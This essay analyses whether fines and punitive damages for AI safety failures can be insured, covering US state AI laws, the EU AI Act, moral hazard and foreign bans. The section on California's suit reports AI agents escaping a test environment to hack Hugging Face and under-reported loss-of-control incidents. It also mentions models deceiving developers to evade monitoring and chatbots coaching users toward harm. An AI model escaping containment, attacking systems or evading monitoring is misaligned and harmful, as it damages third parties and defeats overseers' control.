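# Should Penalties for AI Safety Failures Be Insurable?

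## What it means to insure a penalty

When a regulator fines an AI developer for a safety failure, the developer can ask its insurer to pay. Even if the policy covers fines, the law may not let the insurer pay them. Some places allow it, some forbid it, and in many the answer is unclear because no court has ruled. The same question comes up with punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish and deter.

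Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit. Few people object when it covers ordinary accidents, but covering penalties is harder to justify because the regulator or jury that imposes a penalty wants the company itself to bear it. Insurers still sell this cover. QBE (2025), the North American arm of an Australian insurer, announced a policy extension that pays fines, penalties and defence costs under new AI laws, and gave the EU's AI Act as an example.

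### Four kinds of payment

A company that causes harm or breaks a rule can owe four kinds of payment, and the argument about insurance differs for each.

Compensatory damages are money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to cover a victim's loss. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's records system and the hospital spends $3m on repairs, the developer owes the hospital $3m. Ordinary carelessness is usually enough to make the developer liable, and for some harms, such as injuries from defective products, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Insuring these payments is routine because the hospital recovers its loss whether the developer or its insurer pays.

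Punitive damages usually go to the same victim, but for a different reason. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said they serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, deterrence and retribution, and told courts to presume that compensation has already made the victim whole. In that case, the Utah courts had let $145m in punitive damages stand beside $1m in compensation. The Supreme Court found this excessive and said that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional.

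To win punitive damages, a victim has to prove more than carelessness. Shearer (2003), in *Punitive Damage Awards, Caps, and Standards*, surveyed state malpractice law for Connecticut's legislature. Typically the victim had to show that the wrongdoer acted intentionally or with reckless indifference to other people's rights. Most states required clear and convincing evidence of this, whereas an ordinary civil claim has only to be more likely true than not. A few states required only gross negligence. Michigan's courts used these awards, which they call exemplary damages, only to compensate the plaintiff. These differences matter for AI because a company can be reckless without intending harm, for instance by releasing a model after its own staff reported a dangerous fault.

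A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for breaking a law or regulation, without a criminal conviction. Europeans call it an administrative fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the US securities regulator had imposed on an investment adviser and his firm. The justices observed that the regulator need not pass the money on to victims and can demand a penalty even when no investor lost money. An AI developer might likewise owe a civil penalty for failing to report an incident that harmed nobody. How much fault the state must prove varies by statute. Under the securities laws in *Jarkesy*, the defendant's culpability affects both whether a penalty is available and how large it is.

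Criminal fines also go to the state, but only after a conviction, which normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had a guilty mind. Hardly anyone argues for insuring them. Judges tend to treat it as settled that criminal fines can't be insured, and ask how closely the other payments resemble them. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Northwestern National Casualty Co. v. McNulty* (1962), which IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, quotes at length.

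| Payment | Purpose | Fault usually required | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Make good a loss | Carelessness, sometimes none | The victim |
| Punitive damages | Punish and deter | Recklessness, malice or fraud; gross negligence in some US states | Usually the victim, on top of compensation |
| Civil penalty | Punish and deter | Depends on the statute | The state |
| Criminal fine | Punish and deter | A guilty mind | The state |

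The last column helps show who would lose money under a ban on insurance. If a company has no money and its insurer is barred from paying, the victim loses any compensation owed and the treasury loses any civil penalty. Punitive damages are an intermediate case because the loss falls on a victim, but one the law presumes has already been compensated.

### How a liability policy works

The company pays a premium, usually every year. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a developer with a $10m deductible and a $100m limit on top of it owes $60m, it pays $10m and the insurer pays $50m. If it owes $300m, the insurer pays $100m and the developer pays the other $200m.

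Limits can be far lower for particular kinds of loss. Life Insurance International, citing a Financial Times report, described a QBE wording under which a cyber policy with up to $5m of cover would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model and run up usage at its expense. A policy that covers "AI risks" may therefore pay little for a particular one.

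Exclusions remove whole categories of loss. The standard general liability policy for American businesses excludes most pollution, so a polluter who owes punitive damages will probably get nothing from its insurer. IRMI points out that this is because of the pollution, not because the award is punitive. Where the policy has no such exclusion, most US courts that have ruled on the matter read "damages" to include punitive damages. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code, reprinted by Justia, frees insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts but still requires them to cover negligence.

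Some insurers promise outright to pay penalties. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which covers lawyers in that state, agrees to pay both penalties and legal costs when a regulator pursues one of them over a data breach. More often the promise is conditional. According to *A guide to the insurability of GDPR fines across Europe*, by the law firm DLA Piper and the insurance broker Aon, typical cyber policies cover fines under the EU's data protection law only where insuring them is legal, judged by whichever applicable jurisdiction is most favorable to the policyholder. English policies commonly have a similar condition, according to K&L Gates' *Insurability of Financial Penalties for Personal Data Breaches* (2026). A company with such a policy may not know whether it covers a fine until it makes a claim.

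The duty to defend is the insurer's obligation to pay for the policyholder's legal defence, separate from paying the award. It can be valuable even if the insurer never pays a penalty, because a well-defended company may win or settle for less. Because the two obligations are separate, a legislature can forbid insurers to pay the penalty but still let them pay for the defence. California forbade both for certain suits, to the detriment of a retail chain called Curacao.

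In 2017 California's attorney general sued Adir International, the chain's owner, accusing it of misleading its mostly low-income, Spanish-speaking customers. Adir's insurer, Starr, began paying for its lawyers while reserving the right to change its mind. In March 2019 the attorney general's office warned Starr by letter that state law prohibited it from paying for Adir's defense. Starr stopped paying and asked for its money back, and a federal court ordered Adir to return more than $2m. Adir objected that the state had cut off its insurance before proving any of its allegations. The Ninth Circuit, in *Adir International, LLC v. Starr Indemnity and Liability Company* (2021), conceded that California had "stacked the deck" against defendants in such suits but upheld the law. Adir could still hire lawyers with its own money, and had done so.

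### Legally and commercially uninsurable

A penalty is legally uninsurable if a statute bars insurers from covering it, or if courts do so on grounds of public policy. Adir's penalties were uninsurable under section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code* gives in full. The section applies to criminal cases and to suits that the attorney general or local prosecutors bring under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. In those cases, insurers may not pay a fine, a penalty or restitution (money the defendant must give back), or fund the defence against claims for them. Even an explicit policy clause to the contrary is void.

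California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its AI agents hacked another company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks civil penalties under the same unfair competition law. On a plain reading of section 533.5, no insurer could pay those penalties.

Few places have anything so explicit. *Aon and DLA Piper review insurability of GDPR fines across Europe*, Press Portal's 2018 announcement of the same guide, reports that insurers could cover civil fines in only a few European countries, and only if the company had not acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The question is unsettled in Germany, where lawyers argue it from a general public policy clause in the Civil Code, according to K&L Gates. Where the law is unsettled, calling a penalty "legally uninsurable" means predicting how a judge would rule.

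A penalty is commercially uninsurable when the law allows cover but insurers won't offer it because the risk is too large or too hard to price. Much AI risk may already be commercially uninsurable. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against the nine criteria that insurers have long used to judge new risks. The technology failed three and was under strain on five more. Anthropic warned prospective investors in the filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

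OpenAI seems to have reached the limit already. EconoFact, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its potential litigation might require, and that some AI companies were considering "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money. Despite the name, a company that self-insures still bears its own penalties, so people who want penalties to hurt the company have no reason to object.

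The legal and commercial obstacles are independent. A $1m penalty under California's unfair competition law is small enough for almost any insurer to cover, but covering it is illegal. A $10bn punitive award might be lawful to cover in many states, but it is hard to imagine an insurer offering that much. Legislatures and courts can remove a legal bar, while commercial limits shift as insurers learn. Semafor compares AI with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers first lost heavily because they lacked historical data, then adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and building better risk models.

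### Moral hazard

The main worry about letting insurers pay penalties is moral hazard, which means that a policyholder has less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose, for example, that a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $1bn penalty. A safeguard, perhaps a team that monitors its AI agents around the clock, costs $20m a year and cuts the chance to 1%. This cuts the average annual penalty from $50m to $10m. The safeguard saves $40m a year and costs $20m, so anyone who wants fewer accidents at a reasonable cost would want the developer to buy it.

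An uninsured developer keeps the whole $40m saving from the safeguard, so it buys it. If the developer can insure the penalty in full at a flat premium, one that stays the same however careful it is, the insurer will expect it to have little reason to spend on safety and will charge about $50m. The safeguard would then cost the developer $20m and save it nothing. With a risk-based premium, which varies with how careful the policyholder is, the insurer charges $50m without the safeguard and $10m with it. The safeguard now lowers the developer's premium by $40m, so the developer buys it, as it would have done uninsured.

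| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $50m in expected penalties | $20m + $10m = $30m | Yes |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $50m premium | $20m + $50m = $70m | No |
| Fully insured, risk-based premium | $50m premium | $20m + $10m = $30m | Yes |

The flat premium is also a bad deal for the developer. It pays $50m a year, while a careful uninsured company would pay $30m on average. It pays the extra $20m because the insurer cannot tell whether it is careful. Both the developer and the insurer therefore have some reason to want the insurer to check how careful the developer is. The example also assumes that the developer could pay $1bn. A company that would go bankrupt first has less to lose from the penalty, and so less reason to buy the safeguard even without insurance.

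The dispute over AI is largely about which row describes it. The last row applies only if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place and running, knows roughly how far it lowers the risk, and changes the price accordingly. EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Without it, it is hard to tell the 5% company from the 1% one. Several start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are trying to close the gap. A post by someone who works for that company, published by the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practice or merely shield their policyholders with legal manoeuvres.

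Opponents of insurance argue that once an insurer pays, a penalty no longer punishes the company or gives it a reason to take care. Supporters reply that there is little evidence that bans make anyone more careful, and that supervision by an insurer with its own money at risk may work better than a fine. Most of the US states that have decided the question for punitive damages allow insurance. Others think the answer should depend on fault. An insurer could pay for a company that was careless or that is liable for someone else's wrong, such as an employee's (vicarious liability), but never for one that did wrong on purpose. Another proposal would let a company insure most of a penalty as long as it always pays some of it itself.

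## Current penalties for AI safety failures and whether they can be insured

American states' penalties specifically for frontier AI developers are small, and the statutes have no rule about insurance. The larger sums come from the EU's AI Act and from older consumer protection and nuisance laws, which states have begun to use against AI companies. California bans insurance for penalties under one of those older laws. Whether a developer can insure a penalty therefore depends a good deal on which law the government sues under.

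### New penalties for frontier developers

California acted first with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, which is part of its Business and Professions Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1m per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send the state a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks, failing to report a safety incident, and breaking its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

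New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version in March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The new text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), caps penalties at $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, starting on 1 January 2027. Its list of violations is nearly the same as California's. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurers. They owe $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

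In Illinois, the engrossed text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ceilings of $1m and $3m. This text predates final passage, so details of the act may differ. It would also require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and skipping the audit would be a violation. Developers would have to file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements would not begin until January 2028.

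These laws apply to very few companies. New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue the previous year. Any of these companies could easily pay $1m.

The penalties also don't depend on how much harm the developer causes. Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a biological weapon that kills a hundred people. New York's RAISE Act would require the developer to report this within 72 hours of learning of it. If the developer reports on time, has told the truth about its risks and has followed its own framework, it owes no penalty under the Act, though it may owe the victims' families money under other laws. The state mostly penalises developers for failing to disclose information or keep their promises. Some of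 these failures will be clerical mistakes and others deliberate, which matters for insurance.

### The clause New York dropped

The RAISE Act once had a clause that looks at first like a ban on insurance. The bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), voided any contract term that would "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of a liability under the act. It also voided terms that shifted the liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

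Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill later that year, and the 2026 rewrite did not restore it. The clause probably would not have applied to insurance anyway. A customer who accepts a developer's terms of service takes on liability in exchange for using the model, whereas an insurer does so for a premium. Insurance also doesn't prevent enforcement, since the attorney general can still sue and is more likely to collect if the developer is insured. A judge might read the word "burden" broadly enough to cover insurance, on the theory that a penalty is ineffective if someone else pays it, but the draft was plainly aimed at terms of service.

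The penalties shrank along with the clause. The draft capped them at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. For a developer that had spent $2bn, the caps would have been $100m and $300m. The New York State Senate bill that legislators passed in 2025 set the caps at $10m and $30m, and the 2026 rewrite cut them to $1m and $3m.

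### Fines under the EU's AI Act

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing it access to a model for evaluation.

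Article 99 covers everyone else the Act regulates, and national authorities enforce it. The top fine is 7% of turnover or €35m, for practices that the Act prohibits, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm. Most other breaches carry a maximum of 3% or €15m, the same as under Article 101.

Fines for prohibited practices have applied since August 2025, and under the Act as adopted the Commission could fine general-purpose providers under Article 101 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which would also postpone the fines for breaching them. The proposal did not change the start date for fines on general-purpose providers.

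The Act has no provision on insuring these fines, so whether they can be insured depends on each country's law. Article 101 fines require only negligence, so insurers might be able to pay them in the few European countries that allow insurance for fines.

| Law | Who pursues the penalty | Maximum | When it applies | Rule on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1m per violation | Since 1 January 2026 | None |
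| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court | $1m, then $3m per later violation | From 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, in court | $1m, then $3m per later violation | From 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | National authorities | 7% of turnover or €35m for prohibited practices | In stages since August 2025 | None |
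| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and local prosecutors, in court | $2,500 per violation | Now | Insurance Code section 533.5 forbids cover |

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, relied on the last law in the table when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case concerns a July intrusion in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the state was singling out the company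 over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The newer kind of law might not have fitted the case well. Under New York's and Illinois's definitions, developers need not report a loss of control that injures nobody unless it involves something worse, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that exception covers it.

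Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He also wants them to return any money they obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and end what he calls a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community.

If OpenAI asks its insurer to cover the attorney general's suit, the insurer can pay neither the penalties nor the restitution, because section 533.5 of the California Insurance Code bars coverage of both in suits the attorney general brings under the Unfair Competition Law. The section has no test of fault, so it applies whether OpenAI was reckless or merely careless.

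Surrendered profits aren't among the payments the section lists, unless a court treats them as restitution. OpenAI would have trouble insuring them in any case. In *Adir*, the case about the Curacao retail chain, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier California ruling's reasoning that a wrongdoer whose insurer covered the repayment of illegal gains would in effect keep the gains, and would have no incentive to obey the law.

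OpenAI would then have to pay its own lawyers. It might object that Bonta mainly wants to change how the company tests its models, and that its insurer should at least pay to contest that part. Adir similarly argued that the ban on paying for a defence covered only claims for money, so Starr, its insurer, could still pay to resist the injunction. The judges disagreed because the section bars insurers from defending a claim "in which" the state seeks a penalty, not just a claim in which it seeks *only* a penalty. They also refused to split one claim into a part about money and a part about conduct.

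An insurer that had already started paying might be able to recover the money. Starr did, but only because its policy required Adir to repay anything it turned out not to be owed. A constitutional challenge to the ban would be no more promising for OpenAI than it was for Adir. The judges noted that Adir had never alleged it couldn't afford competent lawyers, which leaves some room for a challenge by a small defendant that the ban actually deprives of a lawyer, but not by a company as large as OpenAI.

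It is less clear whether insurers may defend the nuisance claim, because Adir faced no such claim and the judges had no reason to consider one. The section forbids insurers to defend "any claim" in an action under the Unfair Competition Law in which the state seeks penalties. The judges took "action" to mean the entire lawsuit and "claim" to mean each legal ground within it. On that reading, a single request for a $2,500 penalty bars insurers from defending any part of the suit, including the nuisance claim. OpenAI could reply that Bonta brought the nuisance claim under a different law, and that legislators can't have meant to let the state end an insurer's duty to defend one claim by adding another. Both readings are plausible, though the broader one fits the section's wording better.

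The amount at stake depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents and held both defendants liable for each, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. If a court counted a separate violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5bn for each defendant.

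### A penalty under SB 53 alone

If Bonta sued a developer only for breaking SB 53, for example by failing to report an incident, section 533.5 would not apply. Apart from criminal cases, that section covers only suits under two chapters of Division 7 of the Business and Professions Code, and SB 53 is in Division 8. An insurer that refused to pay would have to rely on section 533, the general rule against insuring wilful acts, or on public policy.

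California courts treat section 533 as an exclusion in every insurance policy, even if the parties didn't write it in. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2022), the California Court of Appeal restated that a policyholder is "wilful" only if it acted for the express purpose of causing damage, or acted deliberately, knowing that damage was highly probable or substantially certain. Gross negligence and recklessness don't qualify, so the section leaves insurers free to cover a good deal of bad behaviour.

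If a developer missed the reporting deadline because someone sent the form to the wrong address, the penalty would clearly be insurable. A developer whose executives decided to hide the report would struggle to get its penalty covered, though the test fits poorly even there. The test depends on whether the company expected damage, and hiding an incident that hurt nobody may not damage anyone. The insurer would answer that the relevant loss is the penalty itself, which a company brings on itself by breaking the law on purpose.

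Section 533 doesn't bar cover for a policyholder who is liable only for another person's wilful act, because the California courts reason that a policyholder who did no wrong has nothing to be deterred from. An AI company might therefore keep its cover if an engineer falsified a safety report against instructions, but that would be much harder to argue if the chief executive had falsified it.

The state's remaining argument is that public policy bars coverage, because section 533 normally prevents insurers from paying punitive damages in California and a civil penalty has the same purpose. The developer could answer that legislators ban insurance when they want to, as they did for two consumer laws in section 533.5, and that they did not ban it when they enacted SB 53 in 2025. The developer seems to have the stronger argument for careless violations, since section 533 itself preserves coverage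 for negligence, but would probably lose on deliberate ones.

The attorney general may be able to avoid the whole argument by adding a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could probably support such a claim. Section 533.5 would then apply to the suit. It forbids cover for "any fine, penalty, or restitution" in such a suit, which on a broad reading includes the SB 53 penalty. A developer buying insurance today therefore can't tell whether its cover for SB 53 penalties would be enforceable, because that may depend on whether the attorney general adds this claim years later.

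### The cost of ending a nuisance

Bonta's nuisance claim could cost more than the penalties, and the closest precedent on insuring it is the ConAgra case. ConAgra, a food company, had inherited through mergers the liabilities of W.P. Fuller, which had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2014 a California judge ordered ConAgra and two paint manufacturers to pay $1.15bn into a fund for removing lead hazards from houses in ten cities and counties. An appeals court limited the order to older houses, which cut the amount to about $400m, and in 2019 the three companies settled for just under $102m each.

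ConAgra asked its insurers to pay its share, but they refused, and the California Court of Appeal sided with them. The judges in the earlier case had found that Fuller promoted the paint while knowing that harm to children was at least highly probable, which made its conduct wilful under section 533. ConAgra argued that it was an innocent party, like an employer whose employee does wrong. The court rejected the comparison because a company that merges with another takes on its liabilities. By the same logic, a company that absorbed an AI lab in a merger could not insure itself in California against liability for the lab's wilful acts before the merger.

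The insurers won because of what Fuller knew, so the ruling does not make the cost of ending a nuisance uninsurable in itself. When the other two manufacturers sought cover, judges in New York and Ohio interpreted the same findings differently. They accepted that the manufacturers knew lead paint was dangerous, but not that they expected or intended the harm. The New York court refused to rule for the insurers without a trial, and an appeals court upheld that decision in March 2022. The Ohio trial court ruled for the insurers on an unrelated ground, that money paid to remove a hazard was not "damages", which was all the policies covered.

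If California's courts follow the ConAgra ruling, OpenAI's cover for the nuisance claim would depend on how much it knew. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and he called the attack the "predictable result" of its culture, as Jones (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*. If he proves that OpenAI knew an intrusion was highly probable, section 533 would bar cover. If he proves only that it was reckless, section 533 would not bar cover, and the outcome would depend on the wording of the policy. Stronger evidence for the state would therefore make an insurer less likely to pay.

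OpenAI's policy may exclude much of the cost of a nuisance order. Such an order would aim to make OpenAI change its own practices, for example by isolating its test environments better. Adir's policy excluded the cost of complying with an injunction. If OpenAI's policy has the same exclusion, the company would pay for those changes itself.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. The complaint names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has threatened penalties in the billions. At the $10,000 maximum, penalties of $1bn would require 100,000 violations.

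Section 533.5 covers only suits under California's own statutes, so it does not apply to these penalties. Florida's ten counts also raise different insurance problems. Some allege negligence or a defective product, and insurers routinely pay damages for those. Another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, which an insurer would resist covering because it is a deliberate wrong. Jones reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. A single policy may therefore have to respond to ten state lawsuits under several sets of rules.

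### Which penalties are worth insuring

A company that earns $50bn a year takes in about $95,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would take to earn each amount.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1m | About 10 minutes |
| Later violation of the RAISE Act | $3m | About half an hour |
| Later violation of the RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | $30m | About 5 hours |
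| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5bn | 11 days |
| AI Act, 7% of turnover | $3.5bn | 26 days |

Insurance is worth buying for losses that would seriously harm a company, but losses it can easily absorb are cheaper on average to pay directly, because the premium has to cover the insurer's costs as well as the expected loss. New York's penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500m, for which $1m is less than a day's revenue. A $1m penalty would also fall entirely within a $10m deductible, so the developer would pay it even if the policy covered penalties and the law allowed it.

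Starr spent about $2m on Adir's legal defence, twice the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. For penalties of this size, the insurer's duty to defend is worth more than its promise to pay them.

The AI Act's fines are large enough to insure, and they could be ruinous for small providers. Under the €15m alternative to the turnover-based cap, a general-purpose AI provider with a turnover of €30m could in principle owe half its annual revenue. Penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law or Florida's equivalent could be larger still, and they are hard to predict because they depend heavily on how a court counts violations. That uncertainty makes insurance attractive to developers but hard for insurers to price. California forbids insurance against penalties under its Unfair Competition Law.

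The dispute over moral hazard also matters more when penalties are larger. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $20m a year and cuts the chance of a penalty from 5% to 1%. If the penalty is $1m, the safeguard saves an expected $40,000 a year, so no developer would buy it to avoid the penalty, insured or not. If the penalty is $1.5bn, the safeguard saves an expected $60m a year, and the terms of the developer's insurance could decide whether the developer buys it.

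## The case for forbidding insurance

A company that can pass its punishment to an insurer escapes the punishment. An American judge used this argument in a 1962 ruling in a case about a drunk driver. Legislators and regulators in several countries have acted on the same idea, mostly by forbidding insurance for fines. None of these bans was written for AI, but Italy's is broad enough to cover fines under the EU's AI Act.

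### A drunk driver and his insurer

Walter Smith, who lived in Virginia, was driving drunk in Florida at 80 miles an hour or more when he hit the back of Edward McNulty's car. He drove away, and police arrested him twelve miles down the highway after his car ran out of petrol. McNulty suffered permanent brain damage. A Florida jury awarded him $37,500 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages, and he tried to collect from Smith's insurer under a $50,000 policy.

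The trial judge held that the policy covered both compensatory and punitive damages. In *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. Edward A. McNulty* (1962), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling on punitive damages. Judge Wisdom, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that compensation exists mainly so that an innocent victim doesn't bear the loss, and it does that whoever pays. Florida and Virginia award punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others, which he thought works only if the wrongdoer pays. A person who can insure against punishment, he wrote, "gains a freedom of misconduct". Nobody disputed that insurance against criminal fines would be void, and he thought the same public policy should apply to punishment by a civil jury.

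Wisdom also argued that the insurer, which had done nothing wrong, would pay in Smith's place and recover the cost from its customers. "Society," he wrote, "would then be punishing itself for the wrong committed by the insured." Here the customers were other drivers, the people Smith had endangered.

There were also practical objections. An insurer's interests can conflict with its policyholder's once punishment is at stake. Smith's insurer refused to settle for $35,000, then conceded at trial that he owed compensation, and never warned him that it would not pay punitive damages. Courts let juries hear how rich a defendant is, so that they can choose a sum that hurts, but normally don't let them hear that the defendant has insurance. A jury could therefore pick a sum to hurt Smith without knowing that someone else would pay it.

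The ruling applies only to deliberate or malicious wrongs and to conduct showing a conscious disregard for other people. Wisdom left insurers free to pay "punitive" damages for simple negligence, which Alabama awarded when negligence caused a death. He also accepted that an employer who took no part in an employee's wrong may insure against punitive damages for it. The ruling would apply to an AI company whose executives ignored warnings about a dangerous model, but not to one whose engineers overlooked a bug.

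Tulane University's catalogue entry for the judges' papers on *Northwestern National Casualty Co v. McNulty* (1962) shows that Wisdom and Judge Gewin at first favoured making the insurer pay. Wisdom then changed his mind, and he revised his opinion twice to meet Gewin's objections. Gewin agreed with the result but wrote separately that he doubted a ban would deter anyone.

### Fines set as a share of turnover

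A regulator can make a similar argument about fines. Under the AI Act, fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the largest rise with the offender's turnover. Scaling fines this way is meant to make them about as burdensome for a large company as for a small one, which makes sense only if legislators assume that the offender will pay.

Suppose two AI developers have annual turnovers of €50bn and €1bn, and each is fined 3% of turnover. The large one owes €1.5bn and the small one €30m. If both are insured for everything above a €10m deductible, each pays €10m. That is 0.02% of the large company's turnover and 1% of the small company's, so a fine that legislators designed to burden both equally now burdens the small one fifty times as heavily. The large company also pays a bigger premium, because its potential fine is bigger, but it would have paid that premium even if it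 had never broken the law.

Insurance can also make a severe fine cost a company no more than a mild one. Under a policy with a €10m deductible and €100m of cover above that, any fine between €10m and €110m costs the company €10m. If the regulator discovers that a careless breach lasted two years rather than two months and raises the fine from €20m to €100m, the company pays nothing more, at least until it renews its policy.

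### Bans already in force

Italy has the broadest statutory ban. Article 12 of its private insurance code, the *Codice delle assicurazioni private* (2005), prohibits insurance that transfers the risk of paying administrative sanctions, and the same sentence prohibits insurance for kidnap ransoms. The article has no test of fault, so it applies to careless breaches as well as deliberate ones, and it isn't limited to particular industries. On a plain reading, it prevents an insurer from paying a fine that an Italian authority imposes under the AI Act. Companies can still insure many of the other costs of a breach. According to K&L Gates, Italian cyber policies typically cover the cost of hiring lawyers and forensic investigators, notifying the people affected and settling their claims.

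New Zealand's ban is narrower but much more thorough. Section 29 of the *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* covers only fines and infringement fees under that Act. It is an offence for an insurer to offer or sell a policy covering them, for a company to buy one, or for anyone else, such as a parent company or an investor, to agree to reimburse the company. Courts also cannot grant relief over the policy, so a company that had bought one probably could not recover its premiums.

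New Zealand's *Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992* had already made such insurance unlawful before the 2015 ban. New Zealand modelled much of the 2015 Act on Australian law, but businesses in Australia could still insure their safety fines when the Act took effect in 2016, as the law firm CBP pointed out in *Consider impact of new work safety laws on NZ operations*.

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, which enforces the Act in its own industry, argues in its fact sheet *Insurance* that safety standards would fall if companies could insure against fines. The fact sheet offers no evidence for this. It adds that companies can still insure against the costs of legal defence and reparation, which is money that a court orders an offender to pay to the victim.

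In one case, an employee of StumpMaster, a small tree-care firm, was removing a palm tree when it fell on a woman, who spent six days in hospital. According to Mondaq's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 has teeth*, the firm had to pay a $90,000 fine and $18,500 in reparation. An insurer could pay only the reparation. The owner complained that the fine would put him out of business, although it was among the smallest that courts had imposed under the Act.

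Britain's clearest ban comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. According to K&L Gates, the FCA forbids firms to insure against its fines because it thinks insurance would make the fines a weaker deterrent. Firms may still insure the legal costs of an FCA investigation. The ban would apply to a bank fined by the FCA over a trading algorithm, but not to an AI developer that is not a financial firm.

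English judges have applied a similar idea to competition fines. After the competition regulator accused several supermarkets and dairies of breaking the law, Safeway admitted liability and accepted a fine of up to £16.5m. It then tried to recover the money by suing the directors and employees it blamed. In *Safeway Stores Ltd and Others v Twigger and Others* (2010), the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. According to New Law Journal's *Damages* (2011), the court reasoned that the Competition Act penalises the business itself, so the liability was personal to the business. One judge thought a company that was personally liable to a regulator couldn't consistently deny in a civil court that it was answerable. Lord Justice Lloyd held that Safeway couldn't recover the cost of dealing with the investigation either.

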